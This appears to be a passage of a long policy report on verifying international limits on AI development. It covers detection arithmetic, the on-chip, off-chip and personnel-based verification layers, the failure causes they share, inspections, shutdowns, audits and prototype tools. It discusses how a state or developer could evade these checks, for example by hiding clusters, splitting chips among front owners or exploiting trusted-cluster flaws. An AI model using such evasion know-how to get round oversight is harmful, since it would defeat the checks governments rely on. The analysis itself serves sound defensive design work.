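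The technical families can also protect each other. A chip may have to show that its approved software ran without interruption, and an electricity meter can help confirm that the chip was never switched off. Trusted chips could report how many operations they performed, and the Verifier could compare that number with the power readings. If the two are inconsistent, at least one is wrong.

The off-chip family can also repeat the weapons test on separate computers. Baker and colleagues suggest using different questions there, so a developer that prepared its model for one set might fail the other. This protects the Verifier against a badly designed or leaked test as well as a faulty chip.

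Technical checks may also protect whistleblowers. If power readings and random samples regularly lead to inspections, the Prover can't assume that an employee's report led to the latest one. This benefit is plausible, but it depends on technical checks leading to questions fairly often, including about Provers that have done nothing wrong.

### The cost in false alarms

An honest Prover can fail a check because a meter is faulty, an employee misunderstood something, or the Verifier underestimated how much computing a job needed. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) discusses other kinds of work that can look like training in power readings. Each family the Verifier adds is another possible source of such mistakes.

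Suppose each family raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of checks on honest Provers. If these errors are independent, the chance that at least one family raises a false alarm in a given check is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9 per cent. A Verifier that checked 20 honest states four times a year would have about five false alarms a year.

If violations are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose one check in 100 involves a developer running secret work in a known data centre. The three families together catch 93 per cent of such cases, but honest Provers are so much more common that only about one alarm in seven is real. A government that imposed sanctions after every alarm would usually punish an innocent party.

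One remedy is to ignore an alarm unless at least two families raise it. This cuts the false-alarm rate from 5.9 to 0.12 per cent, or roughly one false alarm a decade in the example with 20 states.

But the Verifier then misses far more violations, because a violator only has to escape two of the three families instead of all three. The chance of detecting secret work in known data centres falls from 0.93 to 0.60. For hidden clusters it falls from 0.80 to 0.35, which is lower than the 0.50 that the off-chip or personnel family achieves alone.

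The Verifier can do better by treating a single alarm as a reason to investigate. Suppose it investigates every alarm and, to use invented figures again, confirms 90 per cent of the real violations and wrongly confirms 2 per cent of the false alarms.

| What leads to an accusation | Hidden clusters detected | Secret work in known data centres detected | Honest Provers wrongly accused per check |
|---|---|---|---|
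| An alarm from any family | 80% | 93% | 5.9% |
| Alarms from at least two families | 35% | 60% | 0.12% |
| An alarm from any family, confirmed by a closer check | 72% | 84% | 0.12% |

Investigating each alarm protects honest Provers just as well as the two-family rule does, but catches twice as many hidden clusters. The Verifier has to pay for the investigations, and honest Provers would have to put up with one after about 6 per cent of checks on them.

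*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) uses the same idea in a proposal for checking whether satellites carry nuclear warheads. An inspection craft scans each satellite from a distance, with a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, which should produce at most about 10 false alarms across the whole fleet. To resolve each one, another craft moves closer or uses a stronger beam. The design aims for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a single warhead. This scheme also exists only on paper, but it shows how a simple first check can tolerate some false alarms if a better check follows.

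### From an alarm to a penalty

Baker and colleagues set out a series of responses that the Verifier could use after an ambiguous finding, starting with the least disruptive.

The Verifier would first ask the Prover to explain. If a data centre used more power than its declared work seemed to need, the developer might show that its engineers had repeated some calculations to save memory. Baker and colleagues cite an arms control study that recommends a permanent commission where experts from both sides can discuss such problems promptly.

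If the answer is unconvincing, the Verifier can concentrate on the suspicious site or project, perhaps by interviewing more staff or taking more samples. In the earlier training run with 1,000 stretches between checkpoints, re-running 25 stretches gave the Verifier a 22 per cent chance of finding a false one if one in 100 was false. Re-running 250 would raise this to about 94 per cent, but would take ten times as much computing. The Verifier could do that for one suspicious run, but not for every run.

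Similarly, after some ambiguous findings, IAEA inspectors remeasure a facility's nuclear material, which is slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues note that the prospect of such an investigation also gives Provers a reason to keep careful records.

The Verifier can then ask for access that the agreement doesn't normally allow, in steps that reveal more and more of the Prover's secrets. A test that usually returns only pass or fail might return some details. More people might read the confidential declaration, starting with the Prover's own employees. In an extreme case, the Verifier's staff might finally read the code.

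In an emergency, the Verifier could demand that the Prover switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. This would show that no violation was continuing in the declared data centres, but it could be extremely expensive for an honest Prover. It also would not stop a violation in a secret data centre.

Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties for cases that remain ambiguous. Without them, a violator might commit many small breaches, each with a plausible excuse, that add up to a serious one. The enforcing states could impose a small penalty in each ambiguous case, or a larger one in only some of them. The drawback is that some honest Provers would also be penalized.

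Even after confirming a violation, the Verifier may not know whether the government was involved or a company acted alone. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their own territory, since a government should usually discover them before a foreign Verifier does. A government that reported a company's violation would probably not be complicit in it, and a government that failed to report one would have to explain why.

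Having several families helps throughout this process because the Verifier can use one to investigate an alarm from another. If a whistleblower says that a declared model is not the one customers are using, the Verifier can re-run a large sample of its answers. If power readings suggest undeclared work, the Verifier can interview the people who manage those machines. Requiring agreement between two families makes more sense before a penalty than before an investigation.

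Each step also takes time, which a guilty Prover can use to destroy records, move chips or finish the forbidden work. A Verifier working for a rival state is tempted to escalate, because every alarm gives it a reason to ask for more secrets. So the parties would have to agree in advance on how long each step may last and who can authorise the next one. Baker and colleagues think a Prover may find a third-party Verifier easier to trust, but warn that one would take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services.

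## Where the layers share weaknesses or obstruct each other

The calculation that gave three families a combined 80 per cent chance of finding a secret data centre assumed that they fail independently. Baker and colleagues claim only that their six layers are "largely" independent.

Suppose one cause defeats all three families in one case out of five. The Verifier then has its 80 per cent chance only in the other four:

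chance of detection = (1 − 0.20) × 0.80 = 0.64

Even perfect methods could not raise the result above 0.80, because they would still fail in the one case in five where the shared cause occurs. Improving the families' combined figure from 0.80 to 0.90 would raise the result to 0.72, as would halving how often the shared cause occurs. A Verifier with several layers may therefore gain as much by removing a weakness they share as by adding another layer.

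The loss is smaller if the estimate for each family already included the bad cases. The off-chip family's 0.50 would then be an average of 0.625 in the four good cases and zero in the fifth. Adjusting all three families this way gives a combined figure of about 0.72, still well short of 0.80.

### Causes that could defeat several layers at once

The table lists five candidates. The last column is a judgement based on how the methods work, since nobody has tested it.

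| Shared cause | What it weakens | What is most likely to survive |
|---|---|---|
| A closed state programme | Every method that needs access to sites or staff | National intelligence; licence locks in foreign-made chips |
| Failure to track chips | Signed records, taps and meters, which need a known site | Personnel-based layers; licence locks |
| Training spread over many small sites | Searches for large buildings; taps and meters, if there are too many sites to equip | Chip tracking; personnel-based layers; signed records from known chips |
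| Algorithms that need fewer chips | Power meters; personnel-based layers | On-chip records and network taps |
| A compromised trusted cluster | Both off-chip layers, and on-chip checks that use the cluster | Personnel-based layers; tests that run on the chips themselves |

A closed state programme is the hardest case. Baker and colleagues point out that a government could make the designer, factory, cloud provider and user work together against the Verifier. Several of their interviewees said they do not normally defend against this kind of attack.

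Such a state could run its own chips on a military site, staff it with loyal people and turn inspectors away. Intelligence services could still gather information, but Harack and colleagues expect them to reveal only a general picture of the state's activity, such as how much it invests in chips and power.

Losing track of chips can damage several subgoals in turn. A gap in the chip records can hide a cluster of computers from the Verifier. When the Verifier re-runs declared training to check it, it relies partly on the developer having little spare computing power to forge a convincing record. A hidden cluster provides that power, which helps the developer lie about its known data centres. A technician who reported the hidden site would expose both the cluster and the lie.

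### Smaller sites and better algorithms

Training over many sites is difficult because chips normally exchange results after every step, and the connections between sites are slow. Developers can reduce this traffic by letting each site train alone for a while before merging the results. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind used this method, which they called DiLoCo, to train small language models on eight groups of machines with about 500 times less communication than usual.

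If decentralised training works for frontier models, a violator could train one without the large buildings that satellites can find. It would also weaken Scher and Thiergart's proposal to prevent training by allowing groups of chips only slow connections to the outside. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that decentralised training will lose almost no efficiency, so their proposed verification schemes have to cover small data centres too.

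Baker and colleagues think chip tracking and whistleblower programmes could still work, because they apply to chips and people wherever they go. But they also suggest exempting owners of small quantities of chips from tracking. A violator could split 5,000 chips among 100 apparent owners, each of whom might qualify for the exemption with only 50. The Verifier would need to check whether some of these owners were fronts for the same organisation.

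In the extreme case, a violator trains on thousands of consumer devices and uses no AI chips. On-chip and off-chip verification would then both be monitoring the wrong machines. Baker and colleagues expect the personnel-based layers to still work because such a network would need many accomplices. That is true only if the owners know what their devices are computing, and someone who has rented out spare computing power may not know enough to report anything.

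Better algorithms also weaken off-chip verification, because they reduce the number of chips a forbidden job needs. Suppose a data centre has 20,000 chips and its power meters have a 5 per cent margin of error, enough to hide the work of 1,000 chips. A job that needs 10,000 chips would stand out. If better algorithms halved that number every year, the same job would need 625 chips after four years and would fit inside the margin. Baker and colleagues therefore expect off-chip methods to be most useful in the early years of an agreement, or for longer if society becomes better at withstanding misuse of AI.

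Better algorithms can also defeat the purpose of an agreement without anyone cheating. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that a developer may obey a limit on training and still produce the capability the limit was meant to prevent. Models that reason at length can also gain new abilities without another training run, by using more computing power to answer each question. Extra layers of verification don't help here because there is no violation to find, so the parties would have to change the rule. Baker and colleagues also mention slowing progress itself by limiting the making and buying of chips, and perhaps expensive experiments with algorithms, but they call this costly.

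### Hardware and software that several layers share

Both off-chip layers send their data to a trusted cluster to check compliance. A hidden flaw in that cluster could therefore corrupt the verdict whether the evidence came from a tap or from a re-run. One version of the on-chip layer also depends on a trusted cluster, where the Verifier tests the chip's signed log. Running the test on the chip itself, through Confidential Computing, avoids this dependence.

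The technical methods also need similar security measures for their operating systems, firmware and circuits. Baker and colleagues note that the methods may be able to share solutions, which would save money. But if every device runs the same secure operating system, one undiscovered flaw could affect them all. The Verifier could reduce this risk by repeating calculations on equipment from different suppliers. A backdoor in one supplier's machine would then make the results differ, unless the suppliers had coordinated.

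### What other fields have learned about redundancy

Separate suppliers can still make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson showed something close to this in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. At the time, engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having different people write the same program and taking the majority output.

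Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities separately write programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers ran all the programs on a million test cases. Most were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 cases two or more programs failed together, roughly ten times as many as if their failures had been independent. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and students working separately made mistakes in the same places.

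This result is only weak evidence against combining the three families, because a power meter and an engineer have much less in common than two programs written from one specification. It applies more directly to using varied methods within one family. Two teams that write testing software from the same treaty text may both misunderstand the same clause. If the Verifier uses one AI model to inspect code in both the on-chip and off-chip layers, a trick that works on the model could defeat both. The experiment also doesn't imply that backups are useless, since in related work Knight and Leveson found that a majority vote among three versions still failed much less often, on average, than a single version.

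Sagan (2004) argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards can make nuclear sites less secure. One reason is that any guard might help a thief. If one guard in 1,000 would do so, a site with 10 guards has about a 1 per cent chance of employing at least one such person, and a site with 50 has nearly a 5 per cent chance. Guards may also relax because they expect their colleagues to notice trouble, and managers who feel well protected may take greater risks.

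Sagan offers a theoretical argument with examples, so the paper explains how extra protection can backfire but doesn't measure how often. The point about traitors applies well to the Prover's secrets, because every added layer gives more inspectors and technicians a chance to steal something. Strict limits on what leaves a trusted cluster reduce that danger. Extra layers may also make the people who read the meters less careful. An analyst might dismiss an odd power reading, believing that the re-run team would have caught any real violation. To prevent this, each team could record its verdict before seeing the others' results.

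Overconfidence may be the most serious risk for an AI agreement. A government told it has a 95 per cent chance of catching false declarations may stop preparing for a violation, even though the figure depends on untested assumptions about how independent the layers are.

### When one method gets in another's way

Some methods interfere with each other even when they all work properly. AI chips that use Confidential Computing may encrypt the data they exchange, so a network tap between them would record only unreadable traffic. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Prover could disclose the keys only to analysis chips that it supervises, if the hardware allows this. The Prover could also leave Confidential Computing off during normal work and switch it on for occasional tests on a small share of the machines. The on-chip layer could still work, since its only essential feature is secure boot,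 but theft would be easier between tests. Taps designed to encrypt traffic between servers might make up for some of this.

Better security in AI laboratories creates a similar problem for intelligence services. The secure software that a Verifier needs would also help protect model weights from hackers, including those looking for violations. The parties should probably accept this loss, because weak security could let an outsider steal a dangerous model and run it beyond the agreement's reach. Spies would still have human sources, and staff could still report to the Verifier.

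Off-chip methods can also conflict with each other. To check for dishonest training code, the Verifier may want the developer to divide the code into standard parts, which can make it run slower. But to judge whether the chips did any undeclared work, the Verifier needs the fast version. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer could submit both versions, and the Verifier would check that their results were close enough. A dishonest developer could then try to exploit this comparison.

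Two of the methods for counting computing work from power readings also conflict when the chips are used for training. One assumes that the developer used its chips as efficiently as possible. The other, in its strictest form, assumes that the chips never repeated a calculation. Efficient training normally repeats some calculations, so the Verifier can't make both assumptions about the same run.

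Privacy rules can also interfere with verification. A developer could exploit the exemption for small customers by secretly serving them with a smaller model. It would then appear to have used more computing power than it did, and could use the difference for undeclared work.

### Publishing a method or keeping it secret

Publishing designs builds trust but also helps violators, especially when governments are in a hurry and engineers haven't had time to fix the flaws that outsiders find. Baker and colleagues' compromise is to publish some methods and hide others, but a Prover can't confirm that a secret device is harmless.

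Harack and colleagues more usefully recommend open infrastructure with secret test content. The Prover could examine every part of a trusted cluster without seeing the questions in the weapons test. If the questions leaked, the Verifier could replace them much more easily than it could replace hardware.

The parties could also securely store the developer's programs and re-examine them once better methods exist, which needs little secrecy. Even if a developer knows that today's tests would miss its deception, it can't know what tests will find in three years. This could deter a long-running violation, though it wouldn't give an early warning.

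Daley addresses the related problem of investigating possible evasions without publishing instructions for them. The parties would agree beforehand on which threats to test, disclose who paid for the tests and have other researchers repeat them. A panel that both sides trust, or whose members have security clearance, would handle the sensitive work and publish only its conclusions and the range of uncertainty. Daley admits that this does little good if one side doesn't trust the panel.

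### Does more assurance create demands for still more?

Daley's article in the national security magazine War on the Rocks contains a broader objection to adding layers. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered the United States three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections could help because instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they also gave each side a chance to spy. The two countries had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

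No instrument could determine whether three or seven was enough, so each government had to decide how much uncertainty it would tolerate. A large underground cavity could muffle an explosion. Nobody knew how practical this would be, but opponents of a ban could present the worst case as proof that the ban was impossible to verify.

Daley expects AI verification to create a feedback loop. A state fears that monitoring will expose its secrets, so it restricts access. The restrictions leave its rival less certain, and domestic opponents of the agreement use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which then expose more secrets. Better analysis can speed up the loop, because software that finds violations can also extract other information from the same data.

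The three families of verification can reveal more together than separately, which matters to the case for combining them. For example, a series of signed records might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, even if each record contains only a few figures. Combined with satellite images, power use and job advertisements, the records might show when the next model is due. A rival could also store the records and analyse them later with more capable AI.

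The severity of the problem depends on how closely permitted and forbidden work are mixed. Daley draws here on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of how technology with both civilian and military uses affects arms control. Fixed missile silos are easy to recognise and stand apart from civilian industry, whereas a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI data centres fall between the two, because they are large and visible but may serve ordinary customers and the army on the same chips.

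The main reply is that confidentiality technology could protect secrets during verification. Harack and colleagues think states could check rules on data centre computing without exposing military and intelligence secrets, even though they assume agreements may have to cover those uses of AI. If a trusted cluster releases only a pass or fail result, a stricter test inside it need not reveal more. Daley accepts that cryptography can limit what one exchange reveals, under stated assumptions, and would require every official monitoring channel to be "filterable". The monitored state should be able to confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley doubts that this proves much about a whole system facing a hostile state.

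Confidentiality technology therefore addresses part of the objection. It can protect model weights and code, but it is less effective at hiding patterns in the timing of records, and it does not limit what intelligence services learn from other sources. It also cannot settle how much uncertainty a parliament will accept.

Combining families could also slow the loop, because a Verifier may be able to add a second method instead of making the first more intrusive. This works best if the second method exposes very little information, or only information the Verifier already has. The late Cold War is a counterexample to Daley's pessimism. According to Harack and colleagues, new ways of checking missiles widened the political options at the time and helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible.

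A government that demands protection against every imaginable trick will never sign an agreement, so much depends on how governments treat remote possibilities. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws on nuclear experience to advise against worst-case thinking, whereas Harack and colleagues deliberately use pessimistic assumptions. These positions are compatible if engineers use the worst case to find weak points and governments then ask how likely each one is.

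### Monitoring as a source of power

Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could expose sensitive information, hold back innovation and centralise power. Combining the families increases the risk of centralised power, because a single body might know where every large group of chips is, hear confidential reports from employees and be able to stop the chips by withholding a licence. Even if that body were honest, a government would have reason to try to control it.

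A customer's own government could also order the company to hand over the records that the treaty makes it keep, even if the foreign Verifier never reads the customer's prompts. Baker and colleagues suggest encrypting the records and storing them where the data's owner is based. The Verifier could also choose a small random sample from hashes of the prompts, and the company would keep only the sampled prompts. Storing fewer prompts protects customers from thieves as well as officials, but a developer that learns too early which prompts the Verifier has chosen may be able to cheat on the rest.

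The parties could have one institution read the chip records and another interview staff. Baker and colleagues mention a national verification office that hires citizens of third countries as interviewers, which might reassure a Prover that distrusts its rival. But complete separation would lose a major benefit of having several families, since nobody could use one to investigate an alarm from another. The institutions could keep most of that benefit by sharing alarms but not the underlying data.

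Restricting monitoring to large-scale compute is probably the most important limit on abuse, since it leaves ordinary computer users and small laboratories alone. Better algorithms threaten this limit more than any other, because as dangerous work needs fewer chips, the Verifier must either miss more of it or monitor smaller computers. A treaty could require all parties to agree before anyone lowers the monitoring threshold, so that officials cannot gradually extend their own reach.

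## Which methods could be used first and which need years of work

The arithmetic in favour of combining the three families was based on all of them being ready to use, but not all of them are yet. Baker and colleagues expect the personnel-based layers to provide some assurance after fairly little preparation. They think a state could probably get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until research makes substantial progress.

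The families of methods will be ready at different times, which is a reason to use several. A Verifier that relied on one family would have to choose between a weak check now and a stronger one in several years. With several, it can start with whistleblowers and interviews, then add devices and secure chips as engineers finish them.

With the invented detection rates used earlier, personnel-based methods alone would catch 40 per cent of violations at their weakest subgoal. Adding the off-chip family would raise that to 75 per cent, and then adding the on-chip family would raise it to 80. If the on-chip family came second instead, the figure at that stage would be only 60 per cent, because chips that lock without a licence do little to reveal hidden clusters while many unlocked chips remain. In this example, the most useful order is also the order in which the families are likely to be ready.

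### What exists and what is missing

The table combines the research problems that Baker and colleagues list with later work by others. The last column is a judgement. Baker and colleagues list no problems for the personnel-based layers, partly because their research was unclassified.

| Layer | What exists | What is missing | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Reward schemes and some protection in national law | A legal right to report to a foreign Verifier; safe places to do it | Changing national laws |
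| Interviews | Precedents from weapons inspections | Agreed topics; private access to staff | Persuading a rival to admit interviewers |
| National intelligence | Working services in the major states | Enough analysts and sources who know AI | Recruiting well-placed sources |
| Network taps | Paper designs, a simulation and a pilot rack | Taps made in quantity; trusted clusters; proof that traffic came only from declared work | Analysing the traffic from training |
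| Analog sensors | Ordinary power meters; small-scale re-runs of finished models | Tests for deceptive code; good estimates of how efficiently chips can run; tamper-proof enclosures | Tests for deceptive code |
| Security features in AI chips | Secure boot and Confidential Computing that a state could probably defeat | Open, well-tested designs; a way to check chips against them; software that finds disguised weights | Getting new designs into leading chips and replacing old ones |

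The obstacles to the personnel-based layers are mostly political, so governments could remove them quickly if they wanted to. Money and urgency may help less with the technical layers, because some of their problems have no known solution.

Baker and colleagues suggest that researchers first develop designs for the technical layers and try them in pilot programmes. Leading attackers, perhaps from intelligence agencies or an international competition, would then try to break the designs, and manufacturers would produce them only after that. They suggest this order because skilled attackers and chip manufacturers have little time to spare, so researchers should bring them designs worth that time.

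### Whether this is still parallel use

In the first stage, all three of a Verifier's layers would be personnel-based, so a small, loyal team could defeat all of them. The Verifier would have no backup from another family of methods until the first technical layer works.

Even then, the earlier methods have to remain effective. Automation, for example, may remove the people who would witness false declarations. In the invented example, personnel-based methods catch 40 per cent of false declarations and off-chip methods catch 60 per cent, for a combined 76 per cent. If automation had cut the personnel-based figure to 10 per cent by the time the off-chip devices were ready, the combined figure would be 64 per cent.

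The same could happen one stage later. Better algorithms will make dangerous jobs small enough to fit within a power meter's error margin, perhaps before secure chips are common. In the worst case, each family of methods would replace the one before it with little overlap.

The argument from timing supports parallel use only if the gaps between stages are short. Researchers therefore have to develop the families of methods at the same time, even though governments can introduce them one after another. If work on secure chips waited until the taps were finished, the taps might be losing their value by the time the chips were ready.

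### What an agreement signed now would rest on

Experts disagree about how much a Verifier could do with today's tools. Harack and colleagues think a Prover can already use Confidential Computing on a limited scale to support claims about work that isn't very sensitive. For highly secret work, both sides would first have to invest heavily in data centre security.

Scher and Thiergart of MIRI rely more on physical access, and consider visits to declared sites the only technically feasible way to locate chips today. MIRI later drafted a treaty that would stop the most dangerous AI development while leaving current applications available. The MIRI team believes the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, though advances in AI could weaken it.

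These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different tasks. Baker and colleagues ask whether each technical layer could withstand a determined state while protecting that state's secrets. A Verifier that can send inspectors or has a blunter rule to check needs less from the technology.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) takes this furthest by largely abandoning secrecy. Under its proposal for "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but not change them. They could also question staff and use AI systems to search the files for violations. Chip suppliers would hand over their production and sales records, which inspectors would compare with the chips they could see.

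The essay argues that companies would lose little, because states can already steal their secrets through bribery, hacking or departing employees. It also points out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades.

Verifying an AI agreement is harder than the comparison with warheads makes it look. An inspector standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools, and the company being inspected produces the logs. In the running example, a developer could label the dangerous model in its logs as the old one, and an inspector would need other evidence to notice. Staff messages might provide that evidence, since people who work on a model discuss it. But a state that knew inspectors were coming could move the secret project out of the company.

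Whole-lab inspection could begin soon and would probably catch careless violations by companies. It is much less certain to catch a government that had prepared for it, because inspectors would depend on finding the chips, and supplier records can show how many exist but not where they all are. Governments would also have to accept a loss of secrecy that most other designs are carefully built to avoid.

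### Shutting data centres until the tools are ready

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, thinks a reliable international agreement today would probably need either large-scale inspections or the shutdown of data centres. It warns that without better technology, "pacing" AI could end up meaning pausing it.

A shutdown is easy to check at a known site because a meter only has to show that the building is using almost no power. The Verifier doesn't have to read code or estimate how efficiently the chips ran, and the Prover reveals almost nothing about its models. Whole-lab inspection, by contrast, lets the chips keep running but exposes the Prover's secrets.

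But it would also stop work that nobody considers dangerous, including services that businesses and the public use every day. IFP objects to a proposed ban on AI data centres partly for this reason. Any hidden clusters would become more valuable to their owner once everyone else's chips were off. Because the chips would remain intact, a state could leave the agreement and restart them.

A short shutdown could still make sense in an emergency, or for only the largest groups of chips. But a shutdown looks like a poor way to wait for better tools, because nobody knows how long they will take. The pressure to reopen would grow every month, and governments might accept taps or meters that nobody had tested properly.

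Governments could instead sign a narrower agreement. Daley considers one in which the United States and China would have to declare every training run above a certain size in advance and allow monitoring of it, but could make their models as capable as they liked. Each side would get a warning of what the other was building, so an undetected violation would harm it less than under a cap. The 1963 test ban similarly left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check, but this meant governments could legally continue them.

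### The Institute for Progress plan

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. IFP responded with 23 recommendations, several of which concern verification.

Its central proposal is a consortium of government, industry and philanthropic funders, co-led by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. The consortium would decide what it most needs to verify and by when, then fund the engineers and lend them AI hardware to experiment on and attack.

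IFP would offer prizes for well-defined problems, such as identifying a type of job from power readings. It also proposes a larger contest in which each team would get a small cluster, using less than about a megawatt, to run real AI work. The teams would make mock agreements with one another, and organisers would reward a team for breaking an agreement without being caught or for proving that another team had broken one.

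Such a contest could produce measured detection rates, which we badly need to support the case for combining families. But a megawatt can power only about 1,000 H100s, so the contest would test taps, meters and chip features much better than it would test searches for hidden data centres, or methods that depend on whether hundreds of employees can keep a secret.

After the contest, the consortium would organise the construction of a complete data centre designed for verification, and intelligence agencies would help look for ways to cheat in it. IFP also wants two government research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, to fund prototypes and the science behind them. It cites Project Vela, the American research programme on detecting Soviet nuclear tests, as a precedent.

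The plan uses all three families. Most of the technical work would go into off-chip devices, re-runs and stronger Confidential Computing. Separately, IFP recommends legal protection for whistleblowers, a joint intelligence unit focused on Chinese technology, and ways for American agencies to monitor foreign computing power without permission. The plan's weakness is that a Chinese Verifier would have little reason to trust devices designed by a consortium of only American companies and agencies.

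Shih and colleagues address that problem more directly by discussing how the two countries could carry out verification research that both would trust. They divide the methods into those based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and regard them as complementary, though some are more mature than others.

### An audit with an error of 6 per cent

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose letting companies keep all their chips running but changing what the chips are used for. In their example, a company cuts the share of its computing used to make AI more capable from 66 to 20 per cent, and then uses more than half of its computing to serve customers.

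The company logs every job, including who ran it, on which chips, and with what data. AI systems and staff then sort the jobs into capabilities work and other work. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as other work. An outside auditor checks the result.

Dean and Larsen argue that this basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6 per cent even under that pressure, though this figure doesn't come from a trial.

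Suppose it means 6 per cent of all the company's computing. A company with 200,000 chips could then misreport the work of 12,000, and one that claimed to use 20 per cent for capabilities research might really be using 26. That is still far below 66, so the audit could show that a large shift had taken place. But the audit would be too imprecise to rule out a single forbidden training run, because 12,000 chips are more than enough for one.

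Some errors could occur without an outright lie. A company might use outside computing power or describe capabilities research as safety research. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies explicitly state that they do neither, and publish the figures somewhere that carries legal liability, such as their financial reports.

Liability works on companies but not on a government that is cheating. In RAND's terms, the basic scheme is a declaration with an audit. It isn't an on-chip, off-chip or personnel-based method, because it starts from logs that the company keeps about itself. Meters, taps or signed chip records could make those logs harder to fake, but a hidden state data centre would not appear in them.

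The scheme might still be a useful first step. *AI 2040: Plan A*, an earlier proposal from the AI Futures Project, has countries coordinate internationally before they introduce serious rules at home. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Dean and Larsen, now suggest that it may be better to start with domestic rules and expand from there. One reason is that slowing American companies would also leave Chinese companies with less to copy or steal.

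IFP thinks domestic enforcement may be possible without new technology, because the government can threaten companies with legal action. Starting with domestic enforcement would also give auditors practice. They would learn how often logs from honest companies contain mistakes, which would help them judge false alarms later, but they would learn much less about how a hostile state might cheat.

### Working prototypes

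Several teams have already built equipment. Amodo describes its own rack for re-running answers and a testbed run by Lucid Computing, a startup that has fitted monitoring equipment to H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team of attackers decides how to test the monitoring equipment and publishes the results, including the failures. This is close to what Baker and colleagues recommended, which was to have experts attack the equipment before it is mass-produced.

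Cryptographic proofs have also become much faster. In November 2026, Anthropic and its collaborators released FlashProve, which proves that a particular model produced a particular answer. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100. The team tested it on a model with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token.

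At that speed, a 2,000-token answer takes about 18 seconds, instead of the two months the older system would need. In the running example, such a proof would show whether customers were talking to the declared model. Checking a proof for a request of about 1,000 tokens takes around 21 seconds on a single processor thread, so the Verifier could check 3,000 of them in under 18 hours without a trusted AI chip.

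Producing the proofs still takes about 72 times the normal amount of computing per chip, and 94 times under the heaviest load tested. If the Verifier asked for proof of one answer in every 1,000, the developer would need roughly 7 per cent more computing. The Verifier would have to choose the answers after the developer had sent them, because otherwise the developer could run the declared model only for those answers.

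FlashProve is a prototype, and Anthropic doesn't promise that the published method, the formal proofs and the working code all match. It also covers only individual answers, so a developer could prove every answer it gave to customers and still use other chips to train something forbidden. Even so, it could eventually replace some re-runs for finished models, which would remove one reason for building trusted clusters.

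Other designs are further behind. The network tap system described in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* still needs critics to look for flaws on paper before anyone attacks it in a laboratory. The essay says that the field lacks both people and a shared idea of what to build.

### Money and people

In early 2025 Baker and colleagues found that most of the problems on their list were receiving little or no work. The main exceptions were FlexHEG research, which received $4.1 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024, and hardware methods, on which Longview Philanthropy said in 2025 that it expected to spend another $2–10 million. Only part of Longview's money was for verification.

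Those sums are small compared with the price of the equipment. IFP estimates that one rack-scale AI system costs over $3 million, so the 2024 grant would have bought a single rack with little left over. An ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, more than both sums together.

By late 2026 the work had broader support. A government was paying for Lucid's attackers, and a leading AI company was building FlashProve. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, though verification would be only part of the Center's work.

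Specialists are also scarce. IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification, and calls even that optimistic. A workshop in May 2026, described in FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), attracted more than 100 researchers and engineers, but it covered the broader question of how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems. More money may not speed up the work much until the field has trained or recruited more specialists, above all in computer security.

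### What governments have agreed so far

Neither of the two main political agreements of September 2026 lets one state check another. In *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the White House accord with leading American AI companies as a set of voluntary commitments to internal controls and to internal and external review. Reviewers might gain experience that later helps a Verifier, but the accord gives China no way to confirm what they find.

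The US–China dialogue offers a channel for discussing shared goals and threats. The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* reports that Washington also proposed a way for the two sides to notify each other of certain AI incidents that affect national security. Such notices would be a kind of declaration, but nobody would check whether they were complete. China's regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, but they report to Beijing.

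Shortly before the summit, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, rejected any comparison with Cold War arms control. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, quoted in Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Most of the evidence supports him for now if he meant precise checks that also protect secrets. His claim is weaker if he meant any check at all, because the two governments could exchange inspectors or switch off known data centres without new technology, though they have so far been unwilling to accept the sacrifices either would require.

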